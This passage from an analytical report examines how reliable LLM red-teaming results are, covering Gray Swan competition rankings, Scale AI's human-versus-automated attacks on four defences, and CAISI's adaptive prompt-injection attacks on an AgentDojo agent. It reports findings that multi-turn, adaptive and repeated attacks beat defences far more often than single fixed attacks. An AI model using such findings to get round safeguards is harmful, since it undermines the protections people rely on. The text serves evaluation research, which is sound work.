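o3's rank is the least reliable. Gray Swan added the model near the end, when participants had already practised for weeks and collected attacks that worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Even if every chat were independent, that rate would have a margin of error of about 0.26 points, enough to move o3 from sixth place to anywhere between fourth and eighth.

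In a replay experiment, attacks found on the more resistant models transferred better than those found on weaker ones, which again supports the broad ranking. Attacks found on o3 were among the most transferable, which suggests that o3 was harder to beat than its rank implies. But the people who attacked o3 late were also more experienced, so the quality of their attacks may partly reflect practice.

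The models differed less under repeated attacks. In the replays, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The ranking is therefore more useful for predicting how often a single attack will succeed than whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed.

As in the later competition, a few people produced a large share of the successes. The top ten participants together had 8,955 distinct successes, at least 14% of the total. The top five tied at 924 each, which is 21 times 44, so they had probably broken every combination of model and behaviour available to them. If so, their results come close to a crossed design, and the number of chats each person needed against each model would give a comparison of the models free of differences in general skill.

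The overall success rate was 3.5% of chats in this challenge and 3.2% in the prompt-injection competition, but the tasks differed, so the small gap is not good evidence that models had barely improved. The agent challenge included direct attacks through conversation as well as hidden instructions, while the later competition usually required attackers to conceal what they had done. The instructions to participants may also have mattered. Feffer and colleagues ran simulations with five instruction templates, one of them taken from the agent challenge, and found that wording alone changed the success rate. The patterns were similar when they repeated the work with a leading model as both attacker and target.

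### People against programs

In a Scale AI study, Li and colleagues compared experienced human red teamers with six automated attacks on four defences, all built on the same Llama 3 model. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, with 30 minutes each. The people could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks could send only one message.

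| Defence | People | Any of the automated attacks | Average time for a successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from an earlier study) | 16.5 minutes |

These results show that a defence can be weak even if automated attacks rarely beat it. People succeeded on about half of the requests against RR and three-quarters of those against LAT, while the automated attacks combined succeeded on no more than 10% against either. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because the tester, a second person and an AI judge all had to approve a human success, while an automated success needed approval from only the AI judge and one person.

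As Li and colleagues caution, the results are not a one-to-one comparison of human and automated attacks, and they do not prove that human red teaming is superior. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, and nobody tested how well the same people would have done with only one. But some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internal workings, which the people lacked.

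Later evidence points the other way. Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the target, did about as well as the human participants. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models, did much better, but it could test drafts on the target before submitting one. In the competition's own success rate, a person's unsuccessful drafts count as failures. If the human baseline is calculated the same way, part of GPT-Red's lead comes from counting attempts differently. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

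Scale AI's ranking of the four defences is even less certain. CYGNET looks stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against people. Li and colleagues advise against directly comparing CYGNET's human and automated results, because the automated figure comes from another team that may have set up the model differently. The human results are also uncertain, because the group of testers changed during the study and as few as six people tested each defence.

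People's success rates against RR and CYGNET differ by 0.80 in log-odds. Suppose a different group of six people tested each defence, with both groups chosen at random from a population whose skill has a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale. Differences in skill alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Practice could also have contributed. The testers' comments suggest that they attacked RR first, then DERTA, CYGNET and LAT. One tester joined at the very end of the RR work, and another had finished with CYGNET before finding a method that worked on LAT. RR's low success rate may therefore reflect attackers who had less practice. Successful attacks on RR were also quicker on average than those on CYGNET or LAT, which is some evidence against RR being the hardest to break. But those averages leave out testers who failed, so they can't settle the question.

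### New attackers on an unchanged model

The US government test, run by CAISI, shows most clearly how much a success rate depends on the attacker. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while doing an ordinary task. This model was among the best at resisting such attacks by AgentDojo's own measurements.

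The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of tasks and measured success on another, so the increase does not come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated workplaces that the red teamers had not used during development.

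In log-odds, the increase from changing one model's attackers is 3.5, more than the gap of 2.9 between the strongest and weakest models in the prompt-injection competition. The comparison is only rough because the tasks were different.

The increase reflects the new team's skill, the time it spent and its focus on a single model. CAISI did not separate these, but none of them is a property of the model. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than the previous version had. CAISI gives no result for the previous version against the new attacks, so it is unclear how much of that improvement would remain against attackers who adapt.

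CAISI also repeated its attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Some tasks remained difficult however often the attackers tried, so extra attempts could not replace a better attack.

### The search for reversals

A search found no published model rankings that reversed after an adjustment for testers. This is only slightly reassuring, because few evaluators have published such an adjustment. The main results of *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* held up after adjustment, but Meta's Llama 2 figures and the Crucible comparison of manual and automated attacks were not adjusted for skill.

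Researchers have overturned comparisons for other reasons. Huang and colleagues, who gave their own attack method 392 tries, also reported that Llama 2 was easier to break under certain settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 responses would be harmful rose with the randomness. Most of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from counting an attack as successful if any of many tries worked.

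The Gray Swan competitions are good places to check whether differences between testers reversed any model rankings. In the prompt-injection competition, each of the 13 models had about 145 attackers. That makes nearly 1,900 participant-model pairs, so the average participant attacked about four models. This is probably enough overlap to compare most of the models using attacks by the same people. Gray Swan could do this with a regression on its existing logs, and the order of the closely ranked models would be the most likely to change.
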